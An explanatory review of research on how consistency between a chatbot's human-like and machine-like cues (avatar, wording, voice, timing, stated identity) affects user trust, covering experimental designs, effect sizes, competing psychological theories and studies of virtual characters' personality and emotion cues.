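# Consistency between a chatbot's human-like and machine-like cues, and its effect on trust and attitudes

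## What are human-like and machine-like cues, and when are they consistent?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Users work out what they are dealing with from cues such as its picture, name, voice, wording and response speed. Some cues suggest a person and others suggest a computer program, and a chatbot can have both. Do people trust a chatbot with both kinds of cues less than one whose cues are all of one kind?

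Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, made a chatbot with mismatched cues for an experiment. Its animated avatar looked human, but its wording suggested a program. When the user wrote hello, it replied "This is a chatbot, and the conversation starts." When the user mentioned feeling upset, it replied "Please enter a question." After recommending mindfulness meditation for the user's insomnia, it signed off with "Conversation closed." Another version had the same avatar with wording that matched it. It asked "What can I do for you?" and ended by encouraging the user to keep going.

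### Five kinds of cue

Much of the research classifies cues using a taxonomy from Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents*. They collected cues from published studies, grouped them using theories of how people communicate, and checked the grouping with a card-sorting exercise. The taxonomy has four categories (visual, verbal, auditory and "invisible") and ten subcategories. The invisible category is mostly timing, but it also includes touch and temperature, which matter for robots but hardly at all for chatbots.

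Visual cues include the avatar and its clothing and gestures, as well as typeface, emoticons and buttons. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave one version of a financial-advice chatbot a photo of a human and another version a picture of a computer. Verbal cues divide into content (small talk, jokes, thanks) and style (formality, dialect, sentence complexity). "Nice to meet you" is a human-like verbal cue, while a bare "start" or "quit" is a machine-like one. Auditory cues are everything a user hears apart from the words, so a laugh or a recorded human voice is human-like and a flat synthetic voice is machine-like. Timing cues include a pause with moving dots, which suggests somebody thinking, and a long answer that arrives instantly, which suggests a program.

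The taxonomy has no category for stated identity, meaning what the chatbot or its operator says it is. The closest category in the literature is "human identity cues", from *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021). *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) lists these cues as the agent's name, its gender and the way it refers to itself. But a name such as "David" or "bot#156", the two that Reani and colleagues used for their chatbot, is only a hint, whereas "I am an AI" and "I am a member of the support team" are claims. Stated identity deserves separate treatment because it is the only cue on the list that is plainly true or false.

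Some experiments vary cues from several of these categories at once. In Chen and colleagues' scripts, only the mechanical version says it is a chatbot (the friendly one calls itself "your service assistant"), so stated identity changes along with conversational style. The mechanical version is also the only one to cite a source for its meditation instructions, Baidu Encyclopedia. Reani and colleagues varied tone and thinking dots together, as one "communicative" cue. Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the stated identity in advance. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* describes an experiment in which every participant learned beforehand that the hospital guide was a chatbot, whether it then introduced itself as "Xiaoling" or as "service assistant".

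Researchers choose the cues, but only users can say whether a cue seems human-like, so a careful study asks them. Chen and colleagues had 60 people rate the avatars and the scripts separately before the main experiment. The human-looking avatar averaged 5.06 out of 7 for human-likeness and the robot avatar 2.07. In the main experiment, the human-looking avatar averaged 4.72 with the friendly script and 3.98 with the mechanical one, so people apparently judge a picture partly by the words next to it. In the study by Reani and colleagues, changing the chatbot's name from "David" to "bot#156" barely changed its average human-likeness rating. Few users may therefore notice a mismatch between a human name and a picture of a computer.

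### Two kinds of mismatch

Some mismatches are between two channels, such as a human face with a synthetic voice, or a human-looking avatar with mechanical wording. Others are between stated identity and behaviour, such as when a chatbot says it is an AI and then tells the user how much it missed them, or when an operator presents a program as a human agent but it responds like an automated phone menu. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot with a human photo, a warm voice and a chatty manner has consistent channels, but they contradict its identity if it is labelled "AI".

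Chatbots in ordinary use often combine human-like and machine-like cues. The US immigration agency, USCIS, named its website assistant Emma after the poet Emma Lazarus. *Emma* (2016), an announcement on the government site digital.gov, called the assistant "she" and "a friendly face", and also advertised that it replied immediately, at any hour, to an average of 456,000 questions a month. The agency's own page, *Meet Emma, Our Virtual Assistant*, introduces it as "computer-generated". The human name and face are therefore inconsistent with both Emma's speed and the agency's description of it.

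It is less clear that users experience the second clash as a clash. Someone used to voice assistants with first names may expect an AI to have a name and a pleasant manner, and so see no conflict between the label and the manner. Huo, Li and Lin (2026) allow for this in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, where they point out that disclosing an AI's identity leaves its human-like cues in place but may change how people interpret them.

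Both kinds of mismatch differ from a chatbot's overall level of human-likeness. Huo and colleagues compared two versions of an AI presenter of health videos, one with a more realistic avatar, more gestures and more personal language than the other. This comparison varies the level of human-likeness, but it cannot isolate consistency because the three cues change together. Both videos also carried an "AI-generated" label, so the more human-like presenter was less consistent with its label. The uncanny valley, the idea that almost-human figures strike people as eerie, was also originally a claim about level. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes it as a curve that plots people's feelings against a single scale from artificial to human.

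### Trust and attitudes

Alipour and colleagues use a definition from research on trust between people, in which trust combines three beliefs about the other party: that it is competent (ability), that it means well (benevolence), and that it is reliable and keeps to ethical principles (integrity). A user can easily hold one of these beliefs about a chatbot and not another. For example, they may believe that a shop's chatbot knows the stock thoroughly but is there to sell the most expensive item.

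A mismatch need not affect perceived integrity, warmth and competence equally. A false claim to be human bears most directly on integrity, while stiff wording might lower perceived warmth but leave perceived competence unchanged or even raise it. Reani and colleagues note that a machine-like style can look more professional in a field like finance, so they measured both cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on a feeling of warmth and goodwill. In studies that report a single trust score, a gain in one may cancel out a loss in the other.

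An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of the chatbot or the company behind it, which makes it broader and simpler than trust. Researchers usually measure it by asking about liking, satisfaction or willingness to use the chatbot again. Attitudes and trust are often correlated, but people can dislike a tax-office chatbot and still rely on what it tells them.

Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire ("I can rely on this adviser", from strongly disagree to strongly agree) or by what people do, such as following the advice or handing over money. Most of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed rely on subjective measures, which is a real weakness because the trust people report can differ from how they behave. Alipour and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-like agent, but how much they used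 its advice depended on how good the advice was.

Stated intentions are a form of self-report. Chen and colleagues showed participants a video of someone else's conversation, asked them to imagine having insomnia, and then asked how willing they would be to reveal various facts to the chatbot. The answers have some value, but they are about an imagined situation, and no participant actually revealed anything to the chatbot.

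### The 2 × 2 experiment

Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot a human-looking avatar, then shows half the participants friendly wording and the other half mechanical wording. If the mechanical version earns less trust, the researcher can't tell whether the mismatch is the cause. That version is less consistent, but it is also less human-like, and friendly wording may be nicer to read with any avatar.

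Researchers can test the effect of consistency by varying two cues in a 2 × 2 experiment. Each cue has a human-like and a machine-like version, which makes four combinations, or cells, and the researcher assigns participants to them at random. Two cells are matched (both cues human-like or both machine-like) and two are mismatched. Chen and colleagues used this design, with 60 to 64 people in each cell. Reani and colleagues varied three cues in a 2 × 2 × 2 design, which has eight cells, and all three cues agree in only two of them.

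Write HH, HM, MH and MM for the average trust in the four cells, with the first letter for the picture, the second for the wording, H for human-like and M for machine-like. The advantage of consistency is the average of the matched cells minus the average of the mismatched cells:

$$\frac{HH+MM}{2}-\frac{HM+MH}{2}=\frac{(HH-HM)-(MH-MM)}{2}$$

On the right, $HH-HM$ is the gain from friendly wording when the picture is human-like, and $MH-MM$ is the gain when the picture is machine-like. The difference between these gains is the interaction contrast, which measures how much the effect of one cue depends on the other. The consistency advantage is half the interaction contrast, so we can find out whether consistency matters by looking for an interaction. Some invented averages on a seven-point scale show how this works and where it can mislead.

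| What produces the scores (invented) | HH | HM | MH | MM | Interaction contrast | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like cues to agree | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Each human-like cue helps, whatever the other is | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like cues help only in combination | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| People like cues to agree, and also like friendly wording | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

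If each human-like cue simply helps on its own, the fully human-like chatbot scores highest, two points above one with a human face and mechanical wording. The mismatch doesn't cause this gap. Friendly wording adds the same two points beside a machine-like picture, so the interaction between the two cues is zero and consistency has no effect.

Among people who like cues to agree, the scores show a crossover, with both matched combinations scoring higher than both mismatched ones. Friendly wording raises scores beside a human face and lowers them beside a machine-like one. A pure preference for consistency would produce exactly this pattern, which is hard to explain in any other way.

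Human-like cues that help only in combination produce the same interaction contrast and the same one-point "advantage" for matched cells, yet the consistently machine-like chatbot does no better than either mixture. All of the advantage comes from HH, where one cue strengthens the other, so it can appear even if people don't care about consistency itself. Real cues can behave like this. Seeger and colleagues found that nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human-like, but made it seem more human-like when combined with verbal or identity cues.

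A missing crossover does not rule out a preference for agreement between cues, either. The last row of the table combines a real preference for agreement with a general preference for friendly wording. The second preference is strong enough to raise MH above MM, which removes the crossover. An interaction without a crossover is therefore ambiguous, and the four averages are more informative than a report that the interaction was significant. The MM average is the first one to check.

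Testing whether cues interact also takes a larger sample. If friendly wording helps with one picture and has no effect with the other, showing that the two effects differ takes about twice as many people per cell as showing the effect where it exists. There are also twice as many cells, so the study needs about four times as many people in total. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that consistency is irrelevant.

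Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d or partial eta squared. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that such measures let researchers compare and combine studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that an effect accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to other factors. The usual benchmarks for small, medium and large effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for d, and 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 for partial eta squared. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each cell, the one-point consistency advantage in the table gives a d of 0.67 and a partial eta squared of 0.10.

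## Why might a mismatch lower trust?

Few people object to a picture of a robot or to a friendly greeting. If they trust a chatbot less when it has both, the cause must be how they interpret the combination. Psychologists have proposed several ways a mismatch could lower trust, but there are also reasonable accounts of why it wouldn't.

### Consistency preference

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) thought that people given a list of someone's traits look for a single character that has all of them, and that the meaning of each trait changes to fit the others. The alternative is that people judge each trait separately and add up the results, so that the impression is a + b + c.

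In the best-known experiment, students heard that a person was intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious. The list also included "warm" for 90 of them and "cold" for 76. That one word changed whether they thought the person was generous, sociable or good-humoured. It also changed what the other words meant to them. One student in the "cold" group, for example, described a snob whose intelligence set him apart from ordinary people. But ratings of honesty and reliability, the traits closest to the integrity part of trust, hardly differed between the groups.

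Later research has not supported all of these findings. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists a 2014 study by Nauts and colleagues that found no evidence for the special importance of warmth. People could still form unified impressions even if warmth matters no more than other traits.

The bigger problem is that people can want a unified impression without disliking contradiction. Asch wrote that a contradiction "is puzzling, and prompts us to look more deeply" for a way the traits could fit together. Someone who sees a robot avatar with warm wording may resolve the mismatch in about a second by concluding that the robot is friendly.

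Gong and Nass (2007) argue in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid* that mixing human and artificial cues lowers trust, and they then tested this with talking faces. In their account, people classify each cue as human or artificial but perceive a single speaker, so the two kinds of cue conflict. Resolving the conflict takes effort, and people blame the speaker for it.

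There is good evidence that mismatches take more effort to process. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names another colour. Speech produces similar delays. People are slower to repeat the word "high" when they hear it in a low pitch, and slower to identify a speaker as male when he says "girl". They also take longer to judge whether a person would suit a job if two of that person's traits are inconsistent. But these delays do not show that people dislike or distrust a mismatch.

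To explain the dislike, Gong and Nass rely on studies of how people judge each other. Hendrick found that students liked a hypothetical person less if the person's traits were inconsistent. Argyle, Alkema and Gilmour (1971) studied speakers whose words were friendly but whose face, tone and posture were hostile, or the reverse. Observers rated them as less stable, less sincere and more confusing than speakers whose words and manner agreed. Such suspicion is often justified. Ekman and Friesen argued that people control their words well, their faces less well and their bodies worst, so a lie can "leak" through posture or expression. When Mehrabian asked students to deceive someone, they managed to sound assertive, but they spoke more slowly and made more speech errors.

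It is less clear whether any of this applies to chatbots. The speakers in Argyle's experiment gave conflicting signals about their attitude to the listener, whereas a human face with mechanical wording gives conflicting signals about whether a person or a machine is talking. Leakage also requires the speaker to be hiding something. A chatbot with a robot avatar and friendly wording hides nothing if it says that it is a program. If it has a human photo, a user may believe that a person is replying until they notice the stock phrases. The argument from deception therefore applies much better to chatbots that look human than to those that only talk like humans.

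### Expectancy violations theory

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory to explain how people react when others behave unexpectedly, for instance by standing too close. Lew and Walther (2023), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, apply it to chatbots and later test it against a rival theory. People expect certain behaviour from a communicator based on who it is, its role and the situation. They react more strongly to the same behaviour when it is unexpected. Unexpected good behaviour is therefore rated best, followed by expected good behaviour, expected bad behaviour and then unexpected bad behaviour.

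Suppose that a chatbot's avatar sets the expectation and its wording is the behaviour. Mechanical wording disappoints more beside a human face than beside a robot, because the face led users to expect better. But friendly wording should do best beside a robot, where nobody expected it. A simple formula shows what this means for consistency. Let $b$ be how much users like the wording in itself, $e$ how much they expected to like it after seeing the avatar, and $k$ how much a surprise counts:

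$$\text{score}=b+k(b-e)$$

Suppose friendly wording scores 6 and mechanical wording scores 4, each avatar leads users to expect the matching wording, and $k$ is 0.5. The two matched chatbots keep their scores of 6 and 4 because their wording is what users expect. The robot with friendly wording gains 1 point and scores 7, while the human face with mechanical wording loses 1 point and scores 3. The matched and mismatched chatbots both average 5, so consistency has no advantage overall.

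This balance depends on good and bad surprises counting equally. If only bad surprises count, the robot with friendly wording drops back to 6, the mismatched average falls to 4.5, and consistent chatbots average half a point more. If only good surprises count, mismatched chatbots average more.

Two of Burgoon's own experiments gave nearly opposite results. *Nonverbal Behaviors Social Rewards* summarises an experiment by Burgoon and Hale in which people held a discussion with a friend or a stranger, some of whom behaved more distantly than usual and some more warmly. Distance lowered the partners' ratings, while extra warmth neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered them. *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to Communication* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with computer characters. Characters that surprised people pleasantly were more attractive as task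 partners than the other characters or humans were, but unpleasant behaviour did no more harm when it was unexpected than when it was expected. If that result holds for chatbots, a mismatch could raise trust as easily as lower it.

Under the theory, users may also forgive some mismatches. According to First Look's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, a textbook summary, people who have something to offer can gain by doing something unexpected when its meaning is ambiguous. A user might put up with odd phrasing from a chatbot that has just found a lost parcel.

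Researchers can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that users expected more, or less. A proper test therefore has to measure expectations first, as Lew and Walther did in a pilot study. It also needs a separate measure of which behaviour people like, because a violation counts as positive only if they evaluate it favourably. Expectations may also change quickly. Someone who talks to a fluent language model every day will hardly be surprised when a robot icon greets them politely, so the theory would not apply.

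### The uncanny valley and perceptual mismatch

Masahiro Mori, who proposed the uncanny valley in 1970, gave the example of a prosthetic hand that looks real until one notices that it is artificial. There are two main explanations of why this is unpleasant. According to the category uncertainty account, which goes back to Ernst Jentsch in 1906, people feel uneasy because they cannot tell whether the thing is human. According to the perceptual mismatch account, people feel uneasy because some of its features look human and others do not, even if they know what it is. For example, realistic skin leads the brain to predict realistic eyes, so glassy eyes produce an error signal that people experience as eeriness. This happens automatically, before people consciously reason about what the face belongs to.

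The evidence favours mismatch over two other explanations of the uncanny valley. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) covers 17 articles with adequate methods. Only one of eight relevant studies found the simple valley, in which almost-human figures are the least liked. All four studies of inconsistent features found that the inconsistency made figures more unpleasant. Neither of the two studies of category uncertainty, or difficulty telling whether a figure is human, found that it had this effect, although the reviewers had set aside two studies with more favourable results because they doubted the methods.

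In *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016) compared the two explanations directly. They made computer models of people, animals and objects, and blended each with a photograph of the original. In the human faces, they could adjust the eyes and mouth separately from the skin, nose and eyebrows, so a face might have computer-generated eyes and photographic skin, or be equally realistic in every feature. The 548 participants found the uneven faces only slightly eerier. The effect size (d) was 0.26 when the eyes and mouth were the more artificial part and 0.13 when the skin was. The effect was similar for animals and negligible for objects such as cameras and washing machines.

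The same experiment gave evidence against the category uncertainty explanation. Participants found the fully computer-generated faces eeriest, even though they classified those faces fastest and with the most confidence.

Perceptual mismatch also has trouble explaining that last result. A fully computer-generated face should be consistent, yet it was eerier than any of the mixtures. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay reply that computer models are never truly consistent, because artists find eyes harder to model than skin. This may be true, but they could not remove that inconsistency from their stimuli, so the experiment can't confirm it. Taken at face value, the results show a general preference for realism and a slight aversion to mixed features. A designer starting with a fully computer-generated face would have made it less eerie by adding some photographic features.

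Some researchers suggested that people avoid whatever they cannot place in a familiar category, but MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2017) rejected this idea in *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect*. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, then tested nine kinds of theory at once. They showed 136 people ten kinds of picture, including faces, cats and houses with some parts upside down. Configural processing predicted eight of the nine significant effects, perceptual mismatch six and category uncertainty three. Configural processing is the theory that people learn exactly how the parts of familiar things, above all faces, are arranged, and are disturbed by small departures from that arrangement. The researchers note that the scores depend partly on which hypotheses they chose to test.

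If the eeriness comes from the way people perceive faces, it may have little to do with most chatbots. Clumsy wording isn't a facial feature, and a small, plainly robotic icon probably gives the brain no reason to expect human eyes or human wording. The best evidence for a wider effect is an experiment by Gray and Wegner, one of four that Kätsyri and colleagues counted as support for a mismatch effect. It presented people with ideas instead of faces, and they found it unnerving that a machine might be able to feel.

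A mismatch that makes a chatbot seem eerie may not also lower trust in it. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found mixed results on whether eeriness lowers trust. Only two of the studies were about chatbots, and in 42 of the 53, participants only looked at or listened to recorded material instead of interacting with the agent.

### Accounts with no special cost for a mismatch

Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed the *Computers Are Social Actors* theory in the 1990s. People have scripts for social situations, which are familiar sequences of actions such as greeting, asking and thanking. According to the theory, they apply these scripts to computers without considering that a computer is not a social being. Lew and Walther report that Nass and Moon thought this was most likely when a computer uses ordinary language, fills a role that humans used to fill, and takes earlier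 messages into account. A good customer-service chatbot does all of this. If users follow the script, they should trust the message "I'm sorry, let me check your order" as much under a robot icon as under a photo of a woman in a headset.

But people also have social rules about speakers whose words and manner clash. If they apply those rules to computers, the theory implies that they will prefer consistency, and Nass co-wrote the paper that argued for this preference. The theory implies that mismatches are harmless only if users judge the message and mostly ignore who seems to be sending it.

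A simpler possibility is that each human-like cue helps on its own. Most of the evidence on the uncanny valley fits this fairly well. In seven of the nine studies that Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed on this question, people responded more favourably as figures became more human-like. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* also describes an experiment in which listeners found more human-like robot voices more pleasant and less eerie. They imagined the robots with those voices as looking more human too, so people may fill in missing cues to match the ones they perceive.

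If the effects of cues add up, designers should use the best version of each cue, whether or not they match. Gong and Nass say that most engineers of talking faces already worked this way, and call the approach "modular excellence". One system for teaching deaf children to speak used a computer-generated face because its skin could be made transparent to show the tongue and palate, and a recorded human voice because it was clearer than a synthetic one.

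Cues might also compensate for one another. If warm wording already gives users a strong sense of social presence, adding a human photo may have no further effect. In a 2 × 2 experiment, the three chatbots with at least one human-like cue would then do about equally well, and the one with none would do worse. The two mismatched chatbots would therefore have a higher average than the two matched ones, even though users didn't like the mismatch itself.

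S. Shyam Sundar's idea of the machine heuristic is that machine-like cues have attractions of their own, whereas everything so far assumes that people prefer human-like cues or at least don't mind them. The heuristic is a mental shortcut based on stereotypes, which Lew and Walther quote from Sundar. People think of machines as precise, objective and unlikely to gossip, but also as cold, inflexible and easy to hack. A robotic manner might therefore make a chatbot more credible when it calculates a tax bill and less welcome when it consoles someone after a bereavement. Alipour and colleagues describe an earlier model of Sundar's in which human-likeness also raises credibility, through a different shortcut, so a prediction about trust has to specify the task.

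### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions for an experiment that varies a chatbot's avatar and conversational style. The cell labels again give the avatar first and the wording second, and the entries compare cells within a row. The predictions assume that users like friendly wording, except in the last row, where the measure is perceived competence in a task that suits a machine.

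| Account | HH | HM | MH | MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency preference | High | Low | Low | High |
| Expectancy violations | Second | Lowest | Highest | Third |
| Perceptual mismatch, if wording counts as a feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Category uncertainty, if the mixture leaves users unsure | High | Low | Low | High |
| Human scripts, with users judging only the message | High | Low | High | Low |
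| Human-like cues add up | Highest | Middle | Middle | Lowest |
| Human-like cues compensate for each other | High | High | High | Low |
| Machine heuristic | Lowest | Middle | Middle | Highest |

Researchers cannot use trust scores alone to distinguish consistency preference from perceptual mismatch or category uncertainty, because all three predict a crossover. They would also have to measure eeriness and ask users what they thought they were talking to.

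The most informative cell is MH, a plainly robotic avatar with human-like wording. It should score below both matched chatbots if people want cues to agree, above both if people like being surprised, and between them if the effects of human-like cues add together. If it scores the same as the fully human-like chatbot (HH), that would suggest that users judge only the message or that the wording makes up for the avatar. We can distinguish these two explanations using HM, a human-like avatar with machine-like wording. HM alone is a weaker test because it should score below HH under most of these accounts.

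## Does it matter if a character's words and body language disagree?

Early experiments on clashing cues in computer characters were about personality. A character might talk like an extrovert but stand like an introvert. Both cues were equally artificial, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about a chatbot with a human face and mechanical wording. But in one respect they are a cleaner test of consistency, because neither extroversion nor introversion has the general appeal of friendly wording.

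### Personality

Katherine Isbister and Clifford Nass (2000), in *Consistency of Personality in Interactive Characters*, had 40 people work on a survival problem with a stick figure. In this kind of task, people imagine that they have crashed in the desert and rank salvaged items by usefulness, and the character then comments on the ranking and suggests changes. Its text was either extroverted, with confident assertions, or introverted, with more tentative suggestions. Its posture was also either extroverted, with limbs spread wide, or introverted, with limbs close to the body. They combined each kind of text with each kind of posture, then asked participants what the character was like and how they felt about it. Participants recognised the personality cues and preferred characters whose words and posture agreed.

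Isbister and Nass recruited both introverts and extroverts so that they could distinguish a preference for consistency from a preference for a particular personality. Both groups preferred characters whose words and body language matched. Participants also tended to like a character whose personality complemented their own, so introverts leaned towards the extroverted character and extroverts towards the introverted one.

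Forty people is a small sample for this question. If half of them saw a matched character and half a mismatched one, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a consistency effect only if the effect was large (a d of about 0.9). If the true effect was 0.3, the chance was about 15%. When a study this small finds an effect, it usually overestimates it. The result is some evidence that people prefer consistent characters, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how strong that preference is.

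In the first experiment of *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* (Nass and Kwan Min Lee, 2001), introverts and extroverts visited a bookselling website where an obviously synthetic voice read out reviews. The voice was either introverted or extroverted. The extroverted one was louder, faster and higher-pitched, and its pitch varied more. When the voice's personality resembled their own, participants liked it more and thought better of the review and the reviewer, even though the reviewer had nothing to do with how the voice sounded.

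The second experiment used an auction website and varied the text as well as the voice. The voice read descriptions of items for sale, which were written in either an extroverted or an introverted style. Participants again responded better to a voice like their own, and also to a voice that suited the text. Nass and Lee advised designers to match the voice to both the user and the content if they want users to like and trust the system.

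In these experiments, participants preferred a stick figure whose personality complemented their own, but a synthetic voice whose personality was similar to theirs. People may want different things from a task partner than from a voice reading a sales pitch, or one of the results may be due to chance. Participants preferred consistency in both experiments, which makes that finding more credible. But Nass co-wrote both papers, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either.

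The auction result also has a simpler possible explanation. An enthusiastic description sounds odd in a slow, flat voice, so listeners may have judged only how well the voice read the text and not considered whether the speaker had a coherent personality. The practical advice would be the same, but the result would be weaker evidence that people dislike mixed identities.

### Emotion

Later researchers have mostly studied emotion. *Ambiguous agents* (Ruijten, Midden and Ham, 2016) reports two studies comparing artificial agents that gave consistent social cues with agents that gave inconsistent ones. Consistent cues helped people recognize and remember the agents' emotional expressions, and made the agents more persuasive.

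The recognition result fits earlier research. *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (Torre, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which people identified emotions more accurately when a face and voice expressed the same one. When real faces and voices conflicted, people got more accurate information from the face. But when researchers paired an animated face with an actress's voice, people mostly followed the voice, possibly because the animation was less expressive. Users may therefore resolve some mismatches by relying mostly on the more informative cue.

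It can also be hard to tell which cues agree. Petrova (2026), in *How eye contact shapes the believability of computer-generated faces*, reports that direct eye contact made a digital character's smile or angry glare seem more authentic, while a downward look did the same for sadness. A designer who used eye contact everywhere because it seems friendly would make the sad face less convincing.

A character whose emotions are easier to read could be more persuasive because people understand its message better, even if they don't trust it more. Researchers therefore have to measure trust separately from persuasion.

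In *The Effect of Multimodal Emotional Expression and Agent Appearance on Trust*, Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2019) tested matching and mismatched facial expressions and voices with 84 students and staff at Trinity College Dublin. Participants ranked six objects by how useful they would be for survival in the desert or on the moon. A virtual man then proposed a different order, which moved their first choice to fifth place and their fifth choice to first, and they gave a final ranking. The researchers measured how much participants trusted him in practice by how far they moved toward his order. An actor had recorded each line both smiling and with a neutral expression, so the researchers could combine a smiling or neutral face with a smiling or neutral voice.

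Neither the combination of face and voice nor the choice between a cartoon-like and a photorealistic character significantly affected how close participants came to the character's ranking overall. The combination also had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants rated him. The researchers then looked at individual objects and found one effect of emotional expression, on the object that participants had originally ranked fourth and the character wanted in second place. The table shows how many places participants moved it up, on average.

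| | Smiling face | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling voice | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Neutral voice | 1.10 | 1.81 |

The matched versions average 1.44 and the mismatched versions 1.11, but this apparent advantage for consistency comes entirely from the character who was neutral in both face and voice. The character who smiled in both did no better than the mismatched ones, so there was no crossover interaction. Torre and colleagues suggest that a serious manner suited the emergency, and one participant complained that the tone was wrong for an emergency.

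Even this effect may be due to chance. The researchers reported it although the overall test was not significant, and they could have found it in any of four objects. Its p-value of 0.016 rises to 0.064 after a standard correction for four tests, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

By contrast, in a preliminary analysis of an earlier museum version of the experiment, visitors tended to trust the character more when he had a smiling face and a neutral voice, which is a mismatch. The researchers thought that visitors in the middle of an exhibition might have felt less of the danger than people in a laboratory. The 2021 paper covers the museum research in full, with 597, 78 and 101 people in its three experiments. Torre and colleagues conclude, from results they call exploratory, that people react differently to an expression in both face and voice than to one in only one of them. That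 could be true even if people have no general preference for a match.

Comments from the laboratory experiment suggest that a mismatch could harm how people see a character. One participant who heard a smiling voice from a neutral face was unsure whether the character was deceitful or just ignorant. Another thought the character might seem condescending when he joked about an object. The researchers suspect that people took the combination for sarcasm. But only 22 of the 84 participants left comments, and the trust scores show no sign that such suspicions were common.

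*Exploring the Social Influence of Virtual Humans Unintentionally Conveying Conflicting Emotions* (Choudhary, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) tested stronger mismatches in virtual reality. A virtual man stood behind two boxes and recommended one. His face and voice could each be happy, neutral or unhappy, which made nine combinations. Each of the 22 participants saw every combination three times, with the man's head at different sizes. They rated how trustworthy he was and then chose a box.

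The effect of the face on rated trust depended on the voice, but this interaction was only just significant (p = 0.041, partial eta squared = 0.13). The separate effects of the voice (0.46) and the face (0.21) were larger. People trusted the man more when he sounded happier, and less when his face was unhappy than when it was neutral or happy.

Choudhary and colleagues recommend matched expressions because people react to them more predictably. But matching did not reliably raise trust. The man who looked and sounded unhappy scored lower than the man with a neutral face and a happy voice, and the man who looked and sounded happy did not score significantly higher than that mismatched version. The consistently happy man did score higher than the man with a happy face and an unhappy voice, but an unhappy voice lowered trust in general. Most of this looks like a preference for cheerfulness,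 though how the cues combine may have some extra effect.

Participants also seem to have averaged some of the conflicting cues. They rated a happy face with an unhappy voice as about as happy as a neutral face with a neutral voice. The researchers had not told them what expressions to expect, and in this case at least, participants may have noticed the contradiction less than the researchers did.

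Face and voice did not interact significantly in participants' choice of box. This is weak evidence that a mismatch leaves behaviour unchanged, because there were only 22 participants, even if each made many choices, and they had little reason to prefer either box. The survival task is better on the second point because the character gives reasons that people can accept or reject. Some participants in the laboratory experiment said that the character's arguments had failed to convince them, so the advice itself can matter more than how it is delivered.

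Posture and gestures may matter less than the face and voice. Cowell and Stanney (2005) gave computer characters nonverbal behaviour that earlier research had linked to trustworthiness. Their results supported this link for facial expression, eye contact and tone of voice, but adding suitable posture and gestures did not raise trust further. If people pay little attention to posture, a clash between posture and wording should have little effect on trust. Isbister and Nass's stick figure had no expressive face or voice, so their study may have overstated how much posture matters in a more realistic character.

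Most of these experiments also used very few stimuli. The 2019 survival experiment relied on one actor and two character models, and the box experiment on one virtual man who spoke variations of a single sentence. An odd smile or an unusually pleasant recording could therefore affect every result in an experiment. More participants would make the measurements more precise, but researchers would need more faces, voices and scripts to show whether the results hold for characters in general.

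### Emotion and behaviour

Emotional expressions affect trust more clearly when they conflict with a character's actions. Torre and colleagues describe a negotiation experiment by Antos and colleagues in which computer agents used the same strategy but showed different emotions. Participants tended to choose partners whose emotions matched their actions and rated those partners as more trustworthy. This is better evidence that consistency matters than most of the face and voice experiments provide, because the effect appeared in participants' choices as well as their ratings.

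In another negotiation experiment, by Khooshabeh and colleagues, people tried to sell phone plans to an avatar that had a happy or angry face and bargained in a soft or tough way. Participants' heart output suggested that they felt more threatened when an angry-looking avatar bargained softly. They also looked at its face more, perhaps to work out its intentions.

Such a mismatch matters partly because people use expressions to judge what someone intends. A partner who smiles after a fair deal seems to value the deal, while one who smiles after cheating seems to enjoy cheating. Choudhary and colleagues cite an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. An agent's positive expressions increased cooperation when its strategy was cooperative, but not when it was competitive. People could have responded this way even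 if they didn't dislike inconsistency in general, because the same smile meant different things depending on the agent's strategy.

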